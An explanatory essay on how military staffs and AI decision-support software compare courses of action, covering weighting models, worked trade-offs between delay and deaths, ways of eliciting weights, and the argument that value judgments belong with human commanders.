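# Weighing speed, cost, lives, liberty, morale and risk when AI assists military decisions

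## How military options are compared and where AI comes in

Military planning turns an order into a plan that troops can carry out. Most orders leave room for more than one plan. One may be fast but kill more people. Another may spare lives but take longer and use more fuel, or require soldiers to keep a town under curfew. Armed forces have written procedures for comparing such options, and they have used computers to help since the 1970s. These computers used to mostly sort information, but developers now also offer software that predicts outcomes, suggests plans and ranks them. Any ranking depends on a judgment about how much a life counts against a day's delay, and the source of that judgment is not always obvious.

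Such software is usually called an AI decision-support system. It provides information, or proposes or ranks options, for a human who formally makes the decision. The term does not cover weapons that select their own targets.

### One planning cycle

The US Army publishes its military decision-making process in enough detail for an outsider to follow it from order to decision. The process has seven steps, which *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), an Army reference guide for staff officers, describes one by one. Kuczynski (2023) notes in *Military Decision-Making Process* that staffs need time and training to learn it.

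The cycle starts when an order arrives from a higher headquarters. The staff, meaning the officers who plan on the commander's behalf, works out what the order requires and what stands in the way. It also proposes the criteria for comparing plans, which are the respects in which options differ, such as speed or loss of life. The staff does this before any plan exists to prevent officers from choosing criteria that suit a favourite plan. Each criterion needs a name, a definition, a unit, a benchmark for a desirable result, and a rule for whether more or less is better. In one of the Army's examples, the criterion is casualties over the whole operation and the benchmark is 136, so fewer than 136 is an advantage and more is a disadvantage. A senior staff officer normally drafts the criteria, with weights if the staff needs them, and the commander adjusts both.

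Next the staff develops courses of action, each of which is a complete option for carrying out the mission. The commander may already have named some options to examine and ruled others out. Planners place units on a sketch map and check their strength against the enemy's with rules of thumb, such as three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack. Every option must then pass five tests: it must be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the others.

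The staff tests the remaining options in a war game, playing each plan in turns around a map. The friendly side announces its action, the intelligence officer responds as the enemy, and the friendly side adjusts. For a brigade, one turn covers six to eight hours of fighting and takes half an hour or more to play, so a staff with three hours cannot play three plans properly. After each turn, the leader of the game decides what happened. Officers usually enter both sides' combat power into a calculator to estimate casualties, and the leader adjusts the estimate for factors such as unit morale. The U.S. Army provides no calculator for effects on the population, so the leader relies on judgment and experience to assess them.

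The staff then compares the plans, typically in a table with criteria down the side and plans across the top. The Army lists several ways to fill in the table and warns about the simplest, in which the staff ranks the plans on each criterion, adds up the ranks and picks the plan with the lowest total. In an invented example, plan A uses 10,000 gallons of fuel and results in 40 casualties, while plan B uses 9,999 gallons and results in 80. Each plan ranks first on one criterion and second on the other, so both total three, and a difference of one gallon offsets a difference of 40 casualties.

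Another method on the Army's list scores the worst plan on each criterion 0, the best 100 and the rest proportionally in between. The Army says this method captures a plan's advantages and disadvantages better but demands more mathematics, and it names no method as the best. With only two plans, this method produces the same tie. Adding a third plan that burns 4,000 gallons shrinks the effect of the one-gallon gap on the scores to almost nothing, as it should. So a plan's score can depend on which other plans are in the table.

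Finally, the staff recommends a plan and the commander chooses. The commander does not have to follow the table and may reject every option, alter one or substitute another. The commander also states how much risk is acceptable, and needs a superior's approval for any risk that could wreck the superior's mission. NDU Press (2018) restates the traditional view that deciding is largely an art and that the commander alone should be responsible for it.

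In practice, headquarters staffs take shortcuts when they plan. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the planning process, describes staffs that develop the one plan their commander already wants and add two throwaways for show. In the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, trainers who observe division headquarters report that planners go straight from developing a plan to picking targets, without war-gaming the plan. Any comparison of software with human staffs should consider how staffs actually plan as well as the process described in the manual.

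### Five tasks inside the cycle

The steps mix together five different kinds of work.

| Task | Question it answers | Who does it in the Army's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | What could we do? | The staff, within the commander's guidance |
| Predicting | What would happen if we did it? | The staff, through the war game and the casualty calculator |
| Scoring | How well does each plan do on each criterion? | The staff, from the war game's results |
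| Weighting | How much does each criterion count against the others? | The staff drafts, the commander adjusts |
| Deciding | Which plan do we carry out? | The commander |

A score rates a plan on one criterion, usually from 0 to 1. A weight sets how much going from worst to best on that criterion counts compared with going from worst to best on the others.

The important distinction is between predicting which outcomes will occur and weighting them, which means judging which ones matter and how much. If a staff predicts 40 casualties and the unit suffers 90, the result shows that the prediction was bad. No battle result can show in the same way that a day's delay was worth one death.

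Judgment also enters the comparison outside the weighting row. For example, somebody chose 136 as the benchmark for casualties. The U.S. Army lets leaders base such figures on experience, past operations or an existing condition they consider desirable, and each choice reflects a view of how many losses are tolerable. Deciding which plans to propose also takes judgment, since a plan that nobody proposes cannot be chosen, whatever the weights.

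### What the software does

The best-documented American case is the Maven Smart System, a platform from Palantir. In *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025) describe its use at US European Command, where they serve. European Command is one of the eleven combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run American operations. Ten of the eleven had Maven by April 2025. European Command's staff has moved its planning tools and data onto the platform and uses AI to reassess military options in real time, evaluate incoming information and speed up actions that people have decided on in advance.

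Quinn and colleagues write that most large decisions at that level concern where to send scarce forces and when to change the plan. They argue that the Pentagon has instead put its effort into strikes. A strike has a handful of preconditions, whereas committing a reserve or launching a landing can have hundreds. The article is limited as evidence because they are describing their own programme and give no measurements of whether decisions improved.

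Software like this can handle much of the cycle. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that recognise tanks and soldiers in sensor feeds, combine intelligence from many sources, and generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. Developers also advertise language models that draft briefings. But Wood and colleagues insist that critics and buyers name the specific system they mean, because one type may have a flaw that another lacks. One of their examples is MetaConstellation, also from Palantir, which merges satellite, radar and social-media data and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from the company, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to repeat the marketing.

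Elsewhere, AI that proposes options is still mostly at the planning stage. In Brazil, most of the military AI under discussion detects, classifies and tracks objects and leaves people to work out what to do, according to Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*. They want to add AI agents, programs that can plan, query databases and use other software over many steps. The agents would propose courses of action and prioritize targets or tasks by criteria the command had set, and a human would have to approve any recommendation that affected operations or weapons. Nobody has built a prototype. Braga and colleagues note that such agents become less reliable as tasks grow longer, which is a drawback for military planning.

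The evidence is strongest for AI that supplies information for predictions and much weaker for AI that proposes or scores options. None of these accounts describes a fielded system that openly sets its own weights, and all of them leave the formal decision to a person. But a program that ranks three plans, each best on a different measure, must apply some rule for weighing those measures against each other. If no commander supplied the rule, it came from a designer's default or from the system's training data.

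The division of labour between commanders and machines predates current AI. In *Decision Support Systems*, Tolk and Kunde (2010) report a scheme from a 1999 NATO code of practice that sorts decisions into three classes. In simple decisions, the facts determine what to do, so a machine can take over. Automatable decisions are similar, but some facts are still missing, so a machine can watch for the moment to act. The commander makes complex decisions, and machines may only assist. Tolk and Kunde add that the available tools were best at routine choices under certainty, while commanders most needed help with unique choices under uncertainty. The scheme gives little detail on which features of a complex decision make it unsuitable for a machine to take over.

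### Six values and what can be counted

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) uses a case from an American colonel's experience in Afghanistan that illustrates what a table comparing options might include. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building that may have families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, go in and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Destroying the building is quick and keeps the soldiers out of danger, going in puts them at risk to spare any families inside, and withdrawing gives up the ground.

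**Speed** can be measured in hours or days, but someone must specify whose speed is meant. The U.S. Army's example of a tempo criterion measures how long the enemy takes to reach a certain line, so a longer time is better.

**Cost** covers money, fuel, munitions and equipment. Dollars measure much of this adequately, but they work less well for things that can't be replaced before the fighting ends.

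**Lives** lost can be counted, at least as estimates. The Army's sample criterion counts the casualties a force takes, which in military usage include the wounded. The Army lists civilian casualties separately, as a subject for the commander's guidance. The count doesn't settle how many hours of delay are worth accepting to avoid a death, or whether a civilian's death should weigh the same as a soldier's.

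**Liberty** here means civilians' freedom from confinement, detention and surveillance. Staffs could count detainees, or multiply hours of curfew by the number of people under it, but there is no agreed way to combine a night in a cell and a month under observation in one measure. None of the Army's sample criteria covers liberty, and detainees appear in its planning checklist mainly as people to move and supply. Decision-support software can itself reduce liberty. Wood and colleagues report that Clearview AI, which has offered its facial-recognition system to Ukraine, claims to hold 10 billion images of faces, which it scraped from the internet.

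Commanders gauge **morale**, the willingness of troops to keep going, through proxies such as surveys, absences and discipline. The Army classes it as an intangible and, in its guide, mostly uses it as an input, a reason to expect a unit to fight better or worse than its equipment suggests. A commander may also care about how a plan affects the troops afterwards, and that effect belongs among the outcomes.

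**Risk** involves an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and a judgment by the commander about how much risk to accept. Data cannot settle that judgment. Risk also overlaps with the other five criteria, since it is always a risk of losing something. A staff that lists expected casualties as one criterion and danger to the force as another may be counting the same deaths twice.

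Values that are hard to quantify are easily left out, as they are in Brender's own method for choosing between plans. He tells planners to use only risks that they can quantify and to avoid factors such as public sentiment and enemy resolve, which he accepts are real but which soldiers can affect only indirectly. Planners pick two to four of the gravest risks as criteria, always weight risks to the mission above risks to the force, and choose the plan with the least total risk. He leaves it entirely to the planner to decide how much more the mission counts, whether twice or three times as much. The method is quick and gives a definite answer, but it leaves out liberty, and a staff officer sets a weight that the commander would adjust under the Army's guide.

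### Weights and limits

People comparing military options can give a value such as liberty a weight, so that a large enough gain elsewhere makes up for a loss. They can instead make it a constraint, a limit that no gain justifies exceeding.

A plan with 150 casualties is at a disadvantage against the benchmark of 136, but it can still be chosen for its other advantages. If the commander had ruled out any plan above 136, the 150-casualty plan would not have been considered, however fast or cheap it was. The U.S. Army's process does include constraints of this kind, because it rejects any plan that fails even one of the five tests. Quinn and colleagues describe strike decisions in which collateral damage must be within acceptable limits and lawyers must approve before anyone fires.

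In the rooftop case, a weight on civilian lives would allow the air strike if the fighters posed a grave enough threat. A rule against striking any building that may hold families would forbid the strike, leaving the soldiers to go in or pull back. Constraints like this are simpler for a machine to check, but someone still has to use judgment to set them, for example by deciding how much damage is "acceptable."

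Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, including physical integrity, privacy, freedom and comradeship. They argue that people should make all such decisions and that machines may only carry out those a person has already made. They concede that the boundary is blurred. A guided torpedo clearly carries out a decision, but an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is harder to place. Planning software that ranks plans by weights a commander typed in is similar to the torpedo, while software that learned its ranking from old plans is more like the boat. They also rule out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken strictly, that would forbid software even to choose which three plans the commander sees, so machines could not propose plans, set the weights or decide.

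Few armed forces that buy these systems could accept such a strict rule. The dispute is therefore about which of the five tasks must stay with people, and whether that is because people do them better or because a person must be accountable for them even when a machine would do them well.

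## How weights are set

Whether a person or a program sets the weights, they usually go into a weighted sum, which decision theorists call the additive model. The sum is simple enough to calculate by hand, but most problems come from how people interpret the weights.

### The additive model

The total value V of a course of action a is

V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a), where Σ wᵢ = 1

Here vᵢ(a) is plan a's score on criterion i, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. A planner multiplies each score by its weight, adds the products for each plan and ranks the plans by their totals.

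*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes weights as scaling constants. The paper is about commanders who test plans in very large numbers of simulations, but the description also fits a table on a whiteboard. Weights convert the scores on each criterion to a common scale so that a planner can add them up. A weight of 0.35 on speed therefore means that going from the slowest plan to the fastest adds 0.35 to the total, not that speed makes up 35 per cent of what matters in war.

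A weighted sum is valid only if the value of a change in one criterion does not depend on the level of another. For example, an hour saved must count the same whether ten people die or forty. This condition often fails in war. If a slow plan leaves a brigade fighting into a second week without resupply, each thousand gallons of fuel saved is worth more than under a plan that finishes in two days, so no single weight on fuel can be right for both. A planner can sometimes fix this by replacing fuel and time with a single criterion, such as the days of supply left at the end, or by adding a term to the formula for the combination. Without such a fix, the total can mislead even if the weights were chosen carefully.

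Weighted sums can also rule out a compromise plan that a commander might reasonably prefer. Suppose one plan scores 1 on speed and 0 on lives, a second scores 0 on speed and 1 on lives, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always totals 0.4 and the better of the other two always totals at least 0.5, so no set of weights will put the compromise first. Akay and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums can have this kind of problem, depending on the shape of the set of available options, and point to non-linear formulas that avoid it. Those formulas are harder to explain to a commander, which is probably one reason staffs still use weighted sums.

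### A worked example

The plans and numbers in this example are invented. Plan A is a quick assault on a town, plan C is a slow encirclement with the population under curfew, and plan B is between the two. A higher score is always better, so the cheapest plan scores 1 on cost. Risk means only the danger that the mission fails, because deaths are already counted under lives.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
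|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.35 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cost | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Life | 0.20 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Liberty | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Morale | 0.10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.555 | 0.39 |

Plan A scores 0.35 for speed, 0.05 for cost, and 0.10 each for liberty and morale, for a total of 0.60. It ranks first even though it would kill the most people and is the most likely to fail.

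A's lead is small. If the commander moves 0.05 of weight from speed to life, A falls to 0.55, B rises to 0.56 and C reaches 0.44, so B is now best. If the commander moves 0.20 instead, the totals are 0.40 for A, 0.575 for B and 0.59 for C, so C, the slow encirclement, is best. The predictions are the same in all three cases, so the ranking changes only because of the weights.

### The price inside a weight

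Suppose that A takes 24 hours and costs 40 lives, while C takes 72 hours and costs 10. (B's scores then put it at 48 hours and 22 deaths.) The scale for speed covers 48 hours and carries a weight of 0.35. The scale for life covers 30 deaths and carries a weight of 0.20. The weights therefore fix a trade-off rate, meaning how much of one value a person gives up for a unit of another:

(0.20 ÷ 30) ÷ (0.35 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.91 hours per death

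One death counts the same as a delay of about 55 minutes. A commander who accepts these weights has agreed to lose one more person to finish an hour sooner, but may well not know it because weights of 0.35 and 0.20 look mild and sensible.

If the town is instead nearly empty and expected deaths range only from 12 to 10, the worst plan still scores 0 on life and the best still scores 1, and the weights do not change. But the weight of 0.20 now covers a difference of two deaths instead of thirty, so one death counts the same as about 13.7 hours. That is fifteen times as much as before, only because the plans differ less in expected deaths. A weight can therefore be interpreted only together with its range. Two commanders who both say "Life counts for 20 per cent" may differ by a factor of fifteen in the value they place on a life.

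This causes a problem for staffs that stretch each scale to fit the plans they are comparing. Suppose the original three plans are joined by a fourth, which would result in 100 deaths and falls in the middle on everything else. Nobody would choose it, but the scale for life would now cover 90 deaths. One death would count as much as about 18 minutes instead of 55, and plan A's lead over plan B would grow from 0.045 to 0.125. The throwaway plans that Brender saw staffs add for show can therefore, if they are bad enough, reduce the weight given to lives in the comparison between the serious options.

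Software that proposes courses of action can have the same effect to a greater degree. A program that generates two hundred plans will probably include some extreme ones, which stretch the scales. This can change how much each criterion counts, even though the commander's weights stay the same. An easy remedy is to fix the ends of each scale before any plan exists, as the U.S. Army already does with the criteria, and keep them fixed whatever plans are generated.

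### The staff's decision matrix

Most American staff officers learn a table that looks like the additive model but uses ranks instead of scores. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), a field manual, gives an example with two plans and five criteria. "Fires" means artillery and similar support, and "mass" means concentrating force at the right place. As before, the plan with the lowest total is preferred.

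| | Simplicity | Manoeuvre | Fires | Civil control | Mass | Sum of ranks | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Plan 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Plan 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

Plan 2 wins with or without the weights, but raising the weight on civil control from 1 to 3 makes plan 1 the winner, with a total of 13 to 14 (lower is better). The five criteria don't include casualties, which shows how far a model table can be from the choice a commander faces.

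With two plans, ranking amounts to a weighted vote. Each criterion's full weight goes to the plan that is better on it, however small the advantage. Plan 2 is better on simplicity, manoeuvre and fires, whose weights total 4, and plan 1 is better on civil control and mass, whose weights total 3. With three plans, the ranks are always one step apart, so plans that take 24, 25 and 72 hours are ranked 1, 2 and 3, as if the 25-hour plan were halfway between the other two. The earlier example in which one gallon of fuel cancelled out 40 casualties is an extreme case of the same fault. Weights can't correct it, because they reflect only how much each criterion matters, and the ranks have already discarded how much the plans differ on it.

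Marine Corps University's training lesson *6-16 Rank Comparison* recommends summing ranks to minimise perceptual bias and intuition. But this method still relies on judgment, though less visibly, because it makes the strong assumption that the gaps between consecutively ranked options are all equal.

Officers also make mistakes with the weights, and Captain Jonathan Schropfer describes two in the winter 2016 issue of *Army Chemical Review*. One is that some staffs give an important criterion a small weight because low numbers are good in this table. This is backwards because a small weight reduces the penalty for ranking badly on that criterion, which favours the plan that does worse on it. In April 2016, the Army issued replacement pages for the field manual to correct errors in how to weight criteria.

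The other mistake is to give one criterion so much weight that it cancels out all the others. Schropfer's rule is that the largest weight must be at least 1 less than the sum of the others. If the top criterion has a weight of 6 and the rest also add up to 6, a plan that wins only on the top criterion ties with a plan that wins on all the others. Schropfer notes that with three criteria, any weighting usually breaks the rule. The arithmetic is right, but the rule doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that ranks show only the order of the plans, not how much they differ. Sometimes one criterion should decide the matter, as when one plan kills hundreds more people, and sometimes the same criterion should hardly count because the plans differ by a single casualty.

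The U.S. Army's later guide offers staffs other formats, including short written lists of advantages and a tally of pluses and minuses, though the tally discards as much information as ranking does. It also advises staffs to show the commander the raw figures beside the scores, which is good advice because anyone who sees "40 deaths, 24 hours" can work out a trade-off rate. The guide's 0-to-100 scores keep the size of the gaps, but the basic version adds them up without weights, which amounts to weighting them equally. In the invented example, equal weights would make one death count the same as 96 minutes, even though nobody chose that rate.

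### Asking people for weights

The quickest method is direct assignment, in which the commander, or a staff officer acting for the commander, writes down a number for each criterion. Its weakness is that people tend to judge importance in general, as in "life matters more than speed", when the weights must reflect specific trade-offs, such as how thirty deaths compare with 48 hours.

In swing weighting, the commander takes the range of each criterion into account. He imagines a plan that is worst on everything, with 72 hours, 40 deaths, the highest cost and so on, and picks the one criterion he would most want to move from worst to best. He gives that swing 100 points and rates the others against it. The weights in the example would follow if he gave speed 100 points, life 57, risk 43, and cost, liberty and morale 29 each, and then divided each figure by the total. If expected deaths ran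 only from 12 to 10, he would be comparing two deaths with 48 hours. To keep the same rate of 55 minutes per death, he would have to cut life from 57 points to about 4. Many commanders would balk at that number, and they would be right to question whether they ever meant to equate one death with 55 minutes.

Pairwise comparison sets weights by comparing criteria two at a time. In its best-known form, the analytic hierarchy process, the commander says how many times more important one criterion is than the other for every pair, which means 15 comparisons for six criteria. An eigenvalue calculation then finds a set of weights that fits the answers as a whole. Suppose the commander calls speed twice as important as lives, lives twice as important as cost, and speed six times as important as cost. These answers conflict, because the first two imply that speed is four times as important as cost.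 The calculation gives weights of about 0.61 for speed, 0.27 for lives and 0.12 for cost. The method's main advantage is that it also measures the conflict, and the larger the conflict, the less the weights should be trusted. But the commander is still usually asked about importance, so the answers can be perfectly consistent even if the commander has no range of outcomes in mind for each criterion.

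Commanders can also choose among finished plans without setting weights first. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A computer generates many plans, discards the dominated ones and shows the commander the rest. None of the three invented plans dominates another, so the commander would see all three. Plan B takes 24 hours longer than A and saves 18 more lives, and C takes another 24 hours and saves 12 more. If the plans differed only in time and deaths, choosing B would still imply that the commander values a life at between 80 minutes and two hours of delay.

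A great strength of this approach is that people judge whole plans with real consequences in front of them. Akay and colleagues consider it infeasible when there are many criteria, because fewer plans can then be ruled out as worse than another on every criterion, and the commander may face a list of hundreds. They describe an interactive alternative in which the computer proposes plans, the person reacts and the cycle repeats. For the choices inside the simulations, they would compute weights from the simulation data instead of asking people. This proposal belongs with the case for stating values in advance.

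Swing weighting looks the best suited of these methods to a staff that wants explicit numbers, because only it makes the commander look at the range of possible outcomes before giving a weight. It takes time, and it assumes that the commander already has a settled view. A commander who has never considered how many hours of delay a life is worth may make up an answer on the spot.

### Prices inferred from past spending

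Another approach infers the weights from what people did rather than what they say. Armies constantly spend money on safety, and economists have tried to estimate from that spending the price they put on it.

*Reducing Risks in Wartime Through Capital-Labor Substitution* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2015) estimates the cost of each death avoided by shifting from infantry to tanks in American divisions on the Western Front of the Second World War. Tanks were expensive, but infantry put more people in the line of fire. The paper combines records of 144,534 deaths with data on costs, movements and battles, and holds mission success constant. The Army also reorganised its divisions during the war, which allowed before-and-after comparisons. If the government kept spending on safety until saving another life was no longer worth the money, the cost of that last life saved is the value it put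 on a soldier's life.

In 2009 dollars, the army seems to have valued an infantryman's life at between zero and $0.5 million and an armoured soldier's life at between $2 million and $6 million, at least four times as much in the same war. Judging by the risks they accepted for pay, young American men of the time valued their own lives at $1 million to $2 million.

Probably no one in Washington held that view. Rohlfs and colleagues suggest that soldiers in armoured divisions had more experience, and that the government came to see the imbalance as a mistake, which it largely corrected when it shrank the armoured divisions in 1943. There are other possible explanations. Tanks needed a great deal of fuel and struggled on wet or rugged ground, and before the war conservative officers and budget cuts had slowed their adoption. An army that can't use more tanks will appear to place a low value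 on infantrymen's lives. The estimates are also unreliable. In part of the analysis, the apparent value of a kilometre's advance switched between positive and negative depending on the statistical controls, which suggests that the economists did not always hold mission success constant.

A more recent case concerns the armoured vehicles American troops used in what the government called the Global War on Terror. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) studied about a fifth of the Army's battalions in one theatre over 71 months. The Army first replaced light vehicles costing about $50,000 each with protected ones costing $170,000, then began replacing those with even heavier ones costing $600,000. For infantry units, the first switch cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved. Their preferred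 estimates fall below $7.5 million, a common American figure for the value of a life in public policy. The second switch did not appreciably reduce deaths, although the Army spent $35 billion on the heaviest vehicles in three years.

Gayl (2013), in *Incomplete Rohlfs--Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, objected that Rohlfs and Sullivan did not appear to have considered what killed the soldiers or how well each vehicle survived attack, and that they ignored when units had asked for the heaviest type. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that they had measured each unit's total casualties, rather than casualties per attack, and that their results held up under many controls. The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but timing remains a problem. As they had pointed out, the heaviest vehicles arrived during a relatively safe period, and there were hints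 that the same vehicles would have been worth the money in heavier fighting. They also left out any benefit to the mission. If an army pays for protection against a danger that then recedes, it has not necessarily overvalued its soldiers' lives.

Inferred prices have the advantage of coming from decisions that had consequences, but the method assumes that the government was consistent, which the results themselves call into doubt. This matters for software that learns to rank plans from old decisions. A program that took its weights from American spending in 1944 could count one man in a tank as worth four on foot, and it would have no weight for civilians, because these estimates leave them out. The limits that armed forces write down do not fill this gap. A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval, so it provides a threshold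 but no rate for weighing those deaths against other goals.

### Sensitivity analysis

No method sets weights precisely enough to justify choosing 0.35 over 0.33, so sensitivity analysis varies the weights to see when the recommendation changes. The U.S. Army's field manual gives the reason for doing this, which is that a staff's judgments about weights often change when it looks closely at the plans, and the preferred plan may change with them. The manual also warns against drawing conclusions from calculations with subjective weights, and says that comparing plans one criterion at a time is probably more useful than comparing totals. That warning is fair for a single total, but less so for a set of totals that shows which weights change the recommendation.

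In the invented example, B overtakes A once about 0.041 of weight has moved from speed to life, and C overtakes B at about 0.183. Few people have an intuitive sense of such numbers, so they are easier to use when converted into hours and deaths, with the original ranges and the other four weights unchanged.

| If avoiding one death is worth | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Less than about 75 minutes of delay | A |
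| Between about 75 minutes and 3 hours 40 minutes | B |
| More than about 3 hours 40 minutes | C |

A commander who could never have come up with the number 0.20 can probably say which row of the table matches his priorities. He may also find that he is far from any boundary between rows, in which case the staff would waste time arguing further about the exact weight. Planning software could print such a table beside its ranking with almost no extra work, so that the commander could choose a row himself as well as consider the recommendation.

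Each of the three plans has the same score for speed as for the townspeople's liberty, so disagreement over how to divide weight between those two criteria doesn't affect any plan's total. Moving just 0.03 from speed to risk, however, is enough to bring B level with A, so the commander's time is better spent deciding how much weight to give risk.

But changing one pair of weights at a time can mislead. With equal weights on all six criteria, a death counts the same as 96 minutes, which falls in B's row. Yet A still comes first, with 0.583 to B's 0.533, because liberty and morale, where A does best, now count for more. A careful staff therefore varies all the weights together, across the whole range that reasonable people might defend, and reports how often each plan wins. Equal weights are worth including, partly because they often predict well in other fields, which also matters for the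 argument that machines should do more of the weighing.

The scores need the same treatment. Plan B's predicted toll is 22 deaths. If the true figure were about 15, B would tie with A under the original weights. A casualty estimate that a calculator produces and an officer then adjusts for morale could easily be off by seven. A commander who learns this may do better to have the staff rework the casualty estimate than to spend another hour on the weights.

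## The view that weighing values is the human share of the work

Many writers on military AI argue that machines should predict outcomes and people should decide what those outcomes are worth. Software can improve a casualty estimate, for example, but people must still decide how many hours of delay to accept to prevent a casualty. Avi Goldfarb, who works on the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations, make the fullest argument for this division. They start from an economic claim about what happens when a technology makes something cheap.

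### Cheap prediction and valuable judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, split every decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Officers know a similar sequence as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). In Goldfarb and Lindsay's example from *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a shorter piece for The National Interest, a program can forecast rain from past weather, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies the bother of carrying an umbrella.

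Goldfarb and Lindsay use "prediction" broadly, to mean filling in missing information of any kind. This includes forecasting, recognising a tank in a photograph and translating a sentence. They argue that nearly every impressive AI result up to 2020 was prediction in this sense, including the victories over human champions at Go. Judgment means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each outcome would be. It includes weighting, but somebody must also decide which data to collect and which predictions are worth making.

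In standard economics, when a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. If the price of bread falls, for example, people buy more butter. Machine learning has made predictions cheap to produce, and someone has to judge what the possible results of each prediction would be worth. That judgment should therefore become more valuable.

The rooftop case can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose a commander values destroying a building with fighters on its roof at +10 if it is otherwise empty and −30 if families are inside, and values withdrawing at 0. If the two situations are equally likely and he can't tell them apart, a strike averages −10, so he withdraws. Software that reliably detected families would let him strike only when none were inside, raising his average to +5. But he can get this improvement only if he has decided how much he values each outcome.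 And if he would have withdrawn anyway, deciding those values improves his results only once he has the software. Economists call two things complements when, as here, each makes the other more useful.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model a choice between a safe action, which has the same payoff whatever happens, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the circumstances. Judgment means working out the payoff in each circumstance, which takes effort. The paper finds that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, a condition that matters a great deal in war. When there are very many possible circumstances, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether the prediction lets a machine decide automatically.

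Yet Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment in war notoriously difficult. A commander who faces hundreds of possible outcomes and has no time to value them may take the cautious option whatever the forecast. A better forecast then neither helps him nor makes his judgment more valuable. So the economics supports their conclusion for some military decisions and leaves it open for others.

They also appeal to history. Armies first mechanised movement and firepower, then the collection and distribution of information, and are now starting to mechanise its interpretation. Each time, people moved to another part of the work. For example, guided weapons let smaller forces do what massed bombing had done, but those forces needed more complex command.

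### Which tasks suit machines

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether good data are plentiful and whether the judgment involved is clear, and they do not claim that every task needs a person.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with errors in targeting |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

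Logistics and administration suit machines because peacetime bureaucracy has already standardized the records and settled the goals. A 2022 Georgia Tech article about the research gives the mining company Rio Tinto as a commercial parallel. Its self-driving trucks have plenty of reliable traffic data and need little human help unless a road is closed or blocked. In targeting, an autonomous weapon may have precise orders about what to hit and still fire on civilians because it misidentifies them. Intelligence staffs, by contrast, get masses of data from their sensors, but someone has to notice when a change of mission has made the data irrelevant.

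Comparing courses of action falls mainly under planning, so under this scheme software would support the comparison while people guided and checked the software. But a single comparison can fall into more than one of the table's categories. Fuel consumption has good records and an agreed goal, while the effect of a month's curfew on a town has neither. Even logistics, their best case for automation, can depend on a hard judgment made earlier. They remark that efficient resupply could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined resistance in Ukraine.

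Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that if a commander can define precisely in advance when to act, a single judgment can cover many cases and a machine can apply it, which moves decisions towards the top of the organisation. Otherwise, people lower down must judge each case as the predictions arrive, which Goldfarb and Lindsay expect to be more common in war. They borrow General Charles Krulak's term "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose local choices have political consequences, and add that this corporal will now need to reprogram software. They warn armies not to underestimate the training involved, but offer no evidence that enough such people exist.

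### Judgment as a target

An army that relies on human judgment also gives its enemies a reason to attack that judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if software becomes good at solving a problem, an intelligent enemy will change the problem. The enemy can invent tactics absent from the software's training data, feed it false data, or present targets that are morally harder to judge. Fighters on the roof of an apartment building are one such target, because the attacker must still decide whether to fire, however accurate the weapon is. At a higher level, enemies can spread disinformation, divide allies or dispute the norms behind the attacker's rules of engagement. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, whereas many commentators expect it to make them faster.

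The evidence for these forecasts is thin. It comes mainly from an early reading of the war in Ukraine, according to which AI helped prolong the fighting by strengthening the defence. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, is more specific, citing research by Gartzke and Walsh on drone strikes in Pakistan as evidence that militants under drone attack tend to attack civilians more often. If so, a plan that looks good on lives because it exposes no soldiers may look worse once the staff counts the civilians the enemy kills in response. An analyst or a program can try to predict that response, but whether those deaths should count as heavily as deaths the army causes itself is a value judgment.

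### Why values in particular

The argument so far applies to all kinds of judgment, but weighing values is harder to hand over to AI than most. This is partly because the result of a battle does not show whether a value was given the right weight, so a program has no correct answers to train on.

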